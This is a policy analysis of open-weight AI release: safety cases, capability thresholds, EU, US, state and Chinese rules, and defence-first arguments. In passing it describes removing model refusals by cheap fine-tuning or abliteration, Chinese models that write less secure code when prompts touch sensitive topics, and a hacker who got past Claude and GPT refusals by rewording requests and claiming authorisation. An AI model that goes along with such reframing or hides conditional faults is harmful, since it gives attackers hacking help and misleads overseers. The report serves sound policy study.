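To release a model's weights, a developer would need credible evidence that it can control the risks, and the conditions would get stricter as models became more capable. Özcan and colleagues point to AISI's use of safety cases as an example to follow. A safety case combines a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For a model like GLM-5.3, the claim might be that an experienced hacker with $10,000 could do no more damage with it than with models already available. The evidence would have to include tests after the developer had trained the model further on hacking, and the argument would have to explain why those tests resemble what real attackers would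 do.

AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Security agencies could contribute classified information, which the institutes would turn into guidance without revealing it. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal international standards, but they recommend intermediate steps first because such standards take a long time to negotiate. Until a government makes the standards binding, each developer still makes the final decision about its own model.

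The level for verified researchers is modeled on the way medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records. Weights are harder to protect this way, because a single leak makes the whole model permanently available to everyone. If each approved laboratory had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten laboratories, 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500. Meta tried this kind of access with the first Llama in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A sandbox avoids that danger, but researchers could run only the experiments its operator had allowed for, which might rule out work like Arditi and colleagues' study of refusals.

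### Where should the threshold be?

Any tiered system needs a line between models that are safe to publish and models that aren't, and different tests would put the same model on different sides of it. For example, a rule might restrict any open-weight model with at least half the hacking score of the best closed model tested alongside it. GLM-5.3 reached 89% of Mythos Preview's score when Anthropic counted complete attacks on ExploitBench, but only 21% of the best US score in CAISI's tests on ExploitGym. Under that rule, the choice of test would determine whether Z.ai could publish the model's weights.

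Further training makes it even harder to choose a threshold. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. Two months after releasing it, Z.ai announced a version of the same base model that scored 54.4%. A 40% threshold would have allowed GLM-5.2's release, although more training could raise its score well above that. Regulators could set a lower threshold to leave a margin, but nobody knows how wide it should be because the gains from further training vary, and OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking added almost nothing.

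Specialists also disagree about how urgent the danger is. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on biological risk, one by the US National Academies of Sciences and one by RAND, a research organisation. Both concluded that AI couldn't yet automate the creation of a biological weapon. RAND focused on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. The National Academies, which focused on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, saw less cause for immediate alarm. An institute that relied on RAND's report would probably set a stricter threshold than one that relied on the National Academies' report.

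Developers can misjudge their own models. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has more experience testing for such capabilities than most developers, so its mistake is a good reason to involve outside testers. However, a cautious threshold for release would make a vaccine laboratory or a small security company wait for models that might turn out to be harmless.

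### What if rivals release anyway?

One developer's caution may achieve little if others can publish something similar. If five developers each have an 80% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all five do so is only 33%. This problem, sometimes called the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as more developers reach the same level. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in fields such as biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. They admit that those benchmarks don't measure the dangers that worried Anthropic.

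Withholding weights makes the least difference when a model only matches what people can already download. GLM-5.3 was ahead of other open-weight models in hacking. Kimi K3, one of its leading rivals, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in separate tests by the US and British institutes, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged 20. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, the public would probably have had to wait for a rival to catch up. That might have taken only a few months, but defenders could have used the time to fix more flaws. The leading developer can therefore make a real difference by waiting, though it also gives up the most attention and customers.

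Delaying release also creates a political problem, because someone must control the model in the meantime. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that many experts favour staged release, with access widening as confidence in a model's safety grows. In the same article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Under staged release, a few companies would choose who gets the most powerful tools first. Independent rules for choosing partners would reduce this problem but would take time to write and enforce.

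### Amodei and Huang

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the July open letter on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). After some people concluded that it wanted a ban, Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that month that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

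Amodei thinks open weights can carry more risk than closed models, because developers can't easily monitor their use or withdraw them. Amodei proposes compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to determine how dangerous open models are, but doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. This is a large gap, because a closed model's developer can add filters after a bad result, while an open-weight developer may only be able to withhold the weights.

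Jensen Huang of Nvidia called open models such as Moonshot's Kimi "excellent" and said the United States should embrace them, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two days later, he shared a letter published by Microsoft and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and parts of the US military.

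The comparison with open-source software works better for defenders than for attackers. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can publish a fix that most users will want to install. Defenders would likewise welcome an improved open-weight model, but a criminal has no reason to install an update that restores the model's refusals.

Amodei and Huang both oppose a ban, and differ mainly over whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has a capable model. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Huang's optimism is more plausible for software, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and then repair them, although the Firefox experiment showed that repairs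 can reach users too late. Each man's position also suits his company's commercial interests.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because such weapons would endanger China too.

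## What have governments required or proposed?

No government yet requires developers to test every powerful model before publishing its weights, which is what Amodei proposes. The European Union comes closest, imposing duties on developers that depend mainly on how much computing was used to train a model. The United States has no general federal law on open-weight models, and its recent proposals mostly concern models from China. China regulates the AI services that companies offer to its public, but has so far let developers publish their weights.

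### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Nearly every well-known open-weight language model meets that test.

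Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required, because published weights reveal little about what a model was trained on. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them for free. The developer may check users' identities, but the licence can't limit what they do with the model.

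Because of that last condition, a developer can lose the exemption by adding safety terms to its licence. GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence and would meet the licence test. The full GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't, because Z.ai requires a security review from very large companies that sell access to it. Thinking Machines' ban on using its own models for weapons would raise the same problem.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For an open-weight model, protection from theft matters only until the weights are released.

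The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. Moonshot's Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, was one of the largest open-weight models of 2025. It has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot reports pretraining it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the threshold, so the Commission would have had to designate the model individually.

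A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to comply. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users about risks.

### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a downstream developer as the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Otherwise, even a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters would need a copyright policy. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

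A common estimate for training is

operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its weights to process each token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, far more than researchers have needed to remove refusals, takes about 3 × 10^19 operations (6 × 5.1 billion × 1 billion).

When a downstream developer can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. The billion-token run uses about a thousandth of the lower threshold.

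The main test is much looser. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 10^24. The table compares several runs with their thresholds, assuming the same efficiency and, for the million-dollar run, a price of $2 per chip-hour. It uses Cursor's own account of how much computing the company added to Kimi K2.5.

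| Further training | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, small RL run with 320,000 short answers | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.002% |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 3 × 10^19 | 0.003% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a million dollars of computing | 7 × 10^23 | about 70% |
| Kimi K2.5, Cursor's training of Composer 2 | three times the original | about 900% |

Cursor would count as a provider for making a better coding assistant, but someone who spent $570 training gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests would not. Even the well-funded adversary OpenAI imagined when it tested the model might fall below the threshold for being a provider. Someone who used abliteration would also fall below it, because abliteration involves no training.

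The Commission chose the threshold to decide who should document a model, and it works reasonably well for that purpose. A company that trains a model past the threshold has probably used a lot of new data, which copyright holders may want to know about. The company's duties cover only its modification, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the systemic-risk duties too.

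In principle, the Commission could argue that a small run changed a model's systemic risk significantly by removing its refusals. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission tells developers in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so they would have reason to feel misled by such an argument.

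A lower threshold would still miss most misuse, because the duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A criminal who trains a model at home for their own use isn't supplying it, and a hobbyist who uploads a model without refusals may not be acting commercially. When someone uploads a model as a provider, the duties fall on them and not on the hub that hosts it. Europe therefore relies mostly on the base developer's tests and precautions before release to guard against harmful fine-tuning.

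### What changed in Europe in 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

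These powers work best against companies that want European customers. The Commission could restrict access to a Chinese model on the European market, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. A foreign developer can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding Europe from its model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, that company becomes the provider.

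The EU also amended the Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the changes postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, until December 2027 or later. None of the changes it lists affects the one-third rule, but one bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems built for that purpose and to those whose providers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Providers had until 2 December to comply.

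The new ban addresses the best-documented harm from fine-tuning, which is offenders' use of open image models to produce abuse images. Regulators will have to decide what counts as a reasonable measure when users can remove a safeguard through fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data would be easier to defend as reasonable than training the model to refuse, because filtering is harder to undo.

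### From monitoring to suspicion in Washington

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order also commissioned a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against agreed indicators and prepare to act if the risks grew.

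President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was more supportive of open weights, which it treated as a source of innovation and American influence. The plan left release decisions to developers, proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities, and called for evaluations of Chinese models.

CAISI now does at least some of this monitoring and has tested several of the strongest Chinese models, often within weeks of their release. But the government never decided which results would lead to action, and no restriction followed when CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The White House also has a seven-page voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, dated July 2026, but has refused in a lawsuit to disclose it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,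 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Kimi K3 shifted the debate from open-weight models in general to Chinese ones. In *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*, Prior (2026) reports that officials were discussing limits on Americans' access to Chinese models, limits on distillation, and export controls on weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers would lose access to models they could study and modify. The same debate led industry to publish an open letter against premature restrictions.

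Zhou Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by October the US government had neither banned Chinese models nor punished their developers over distillation. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading Z.ai's models, and it didn't stop the company from training GLM-5.3.

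In November, officials were considering a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model, to search proposed regulations.

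Proposals in Congress go further, though they mainly concern the government's own purchases. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. According to Zhou Zhou, it would also cover models that others have substantially derived from the banned ones by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House on 8 December, so the final clause may differ. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply a similar ban across the federal government and to software built on the models.

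Of the federal proposals, the derivative clause would affect downstream training the most. It would clearly cover Composer 2. Thinking Machines' Inkling models are harder to classify, because the company pretrained them itself but used some training data from Kimi models. Lawyers would have to decide how much training data from Chinese models makes an American model "substantially" Chinese, and the Pentagon would often have to rely on the supplier's account of what data it had used.

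### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that a model is even harder to trace than equipment, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

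The investigators' examples show that this use has become ordinary. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

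This partly undermines the Huawei comparison. Replacing radio equipment means sending people up thousands of towers, whereas a company like DoorDash can manage six months of engineering. Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid the Chinese developers nothing, so those developers couldn't cut them off or raise their prices. Dependence is a stronger worry for the future, because Chinese developers have begun to demand separate agreements from some large commercial users, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

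Hidden behaviour is a more specific concern. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. According to Prior, Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the fear of Chinese backdoors a misconception. As with other conditional misbehaviour, standard tests could miss such a fault, and fine-tuning the model for customer service might not remove it.

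The chairmen made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a few waivers for federal use. The chairmen also want a public programme to build American open-weight models, systematic tests of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

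The bill of materials is the most useful of these for downstream developers. A company that buys a customised model would learn which base model it came from and could look up the base model's known faults. Cursor's customers had no bill of materials when Composer 2 came out.

Almost none of these measures would stop an attacker. As a warning, the chairmen cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule against DeepSeek in American federal contracts would not have affected the attacker.

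### State laws that reach modified models

In 2024, California nearly made developers of base models responsible for other people's fine-tuning. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor a version someone else made from it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A downstream developer would have taken over that responsibility only if its fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

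The bill would have covered the case that the EU's one-third rule leaves out. If someone removed a model's refusals for $20, the company that published the model would still have had to show that it took reasonable care. Opponents argued that nobody can control what strangers do with published weights, so a company's safest course would be to publish nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

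Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Fine-tuning and RL count towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer must have used that much computing itself to be covered, which excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model. By the estimate above, training gpt-oss-120b took about a thirtieth of that amount.

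New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

### China's rules

China's main rules for language models are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm, and is responsible for what the model writes. Research that a company doesn't offer to the public is exempt, and the measures don't require a separate licence for publishing weights.

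A company that fine-tunes Qwen into a public chatbot in China takes on legal duties regardless of the size of its training run. In this respect, the Chinese rules cover more of the companies that modify existing models than the European rules do. But the Chinese rules mainly concern political content, intellectual property and users' rights, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that they give less attention to testing for unexpected dangerous abilities. They also do little to protect people abroad from criminals who use modified Chinese models.

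China's government has also promoted open releases. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from the State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That policy may be changing. Li (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was considering controls on model weights and training data in July 2026, and describes the US and Chinese governments as tightening control over frontier AI.

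If China stopped its developers from publishing their best weights, that would limit the supply of strong open-weight models more than anything the US government has proposed. Attackers would have to use older models or wait for releases from other countries, and so would Cursor, Airbnb and thousands of smaller companies.

### How the main proposals compare

| Proposal | Main risk it addresses | Does it reach downstream training? | Effect on competition | Enforcement across borders |
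|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban models by country of origin | Dependence, hidden faults | Yes, if it covers derivatives | Protects domestic developers, raises costs for companies that build on foreign models | Works on government suppliers, hardly at all on private downloads |
| License releases above a capability threshold | Publication of dangerous models | Indirectly, if the tests include further training | Burdens the strongest developers and may reduce the supply of good base models | Needs China to take part |
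| Make developers liable for harm | Careless release or modification | Yes, if the law says who is responsible | Favours large companies that can pay for insurance and lawyers | Weak against anonymous or foreign developers |
| Outlaw unauthorised distillation | Copying of closed models | Only training on copied answers | Protects the leaders | Evidence and defendants are often abroad |
| Fund open-weight models publicly | Dependence on foreign models | No, it gives downstream developers more to train | Helps application companies and new entrants | Needs no foreign cooperation |
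| Strengthen society's defences | The attack itself | Works whatever model the attacker used | Roughly neutral | Needs little cooperation for software, more for disease |

A ban by origin would hurt most where Chinese models are the best available. The House investigators found that the top American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones, so they pair their restrictions with public funding. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a first step, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But removing the refusals from an American model as good as GLM-5.3 would be just as easy. Funding would reduce dependence on China, but it would not address misuse unless the government attached conditions, such as malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

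Licensing addresses misuse more directly, provided that the licensing body tests what a model could do after others modify it. But a national licence has limited reach. An American one would not have affected Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3, although it could make a real difference if an American developer led in open weights.

Liability encourages caution without requiring a regulator to choose a threshold, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company could lose. A start-up with $5 million would lose no more by causing $1 billion of harm than by causing $5 million, so the law would also have to require insurance. Even then, victims would need to prove which model an attacker had used, and investigators often can't determine that.

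A law against distillation would mainly protect the investment of companies like Anthropic. It could also slow the spread of dangerous skills if a developer such as Z.ai did copy hacking solutions from a closed model. Companies can limit some distillation themselves. Zhou Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that, with new defences in place, distillers could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text, and David Sacks suggested that such measures reduce the need for government action. Chinese developers also have legal sources of training data. According to Bot Mutiny, the House investigators cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories.

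### Defence instead of restriction

Uren argues that governments should give up trying to keep powerful hacking models from criminals, an effort Uren calls "an unwinnable battle". Uren says they should instead improve the security of public and private systems, to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Uren's best evidence concerns closed models. A young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests, insisted that the work was authorised and got what he wanted. If safeguards fail this easily when a company runs them on its own servers, removing safeguards from an open-weight model adds less danger than it seems to.

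This argument is largely persuasive for ordinary hacking. A company that fixes a flaw is protected against every attacker who relies on it, whether they used Claude, GLM-5.3 or a model they had fine-tuned themselves. No treaty is necessary, and downstream developers keep their base models. The money would have to go into distributing fixes as well as finding flaws.

But "unwinnable" is too strong. In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations that take down criminal networks, even though many return within months. One malware service that police disrupted in May 2024 was back by October. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn and thinks it is worthwhile because criminals lose time and trust. Delaying a dangerous model can be worthwhile for the same reason. For example, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders about four and a half months before GLM-5.3's weights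 appeared.

The argument for relying on defence is much weaker in biology. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of computers. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and people in many countries waited far longer for a dose. It would be reckless to let attackers and defenders have the same tools and trust defenders to keep up if the attack were a new disease.

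Current open-weight models don't seem to have reached that point, since OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss added little to what other models could already do in biology. That leaves time for slower defences, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses and stockpiling protective equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can also check each order, which works even if a customer has trained a model in secret. But a customer rejected by one company can try another, so governments would have to make the checks compulsory in every country with a supplier.
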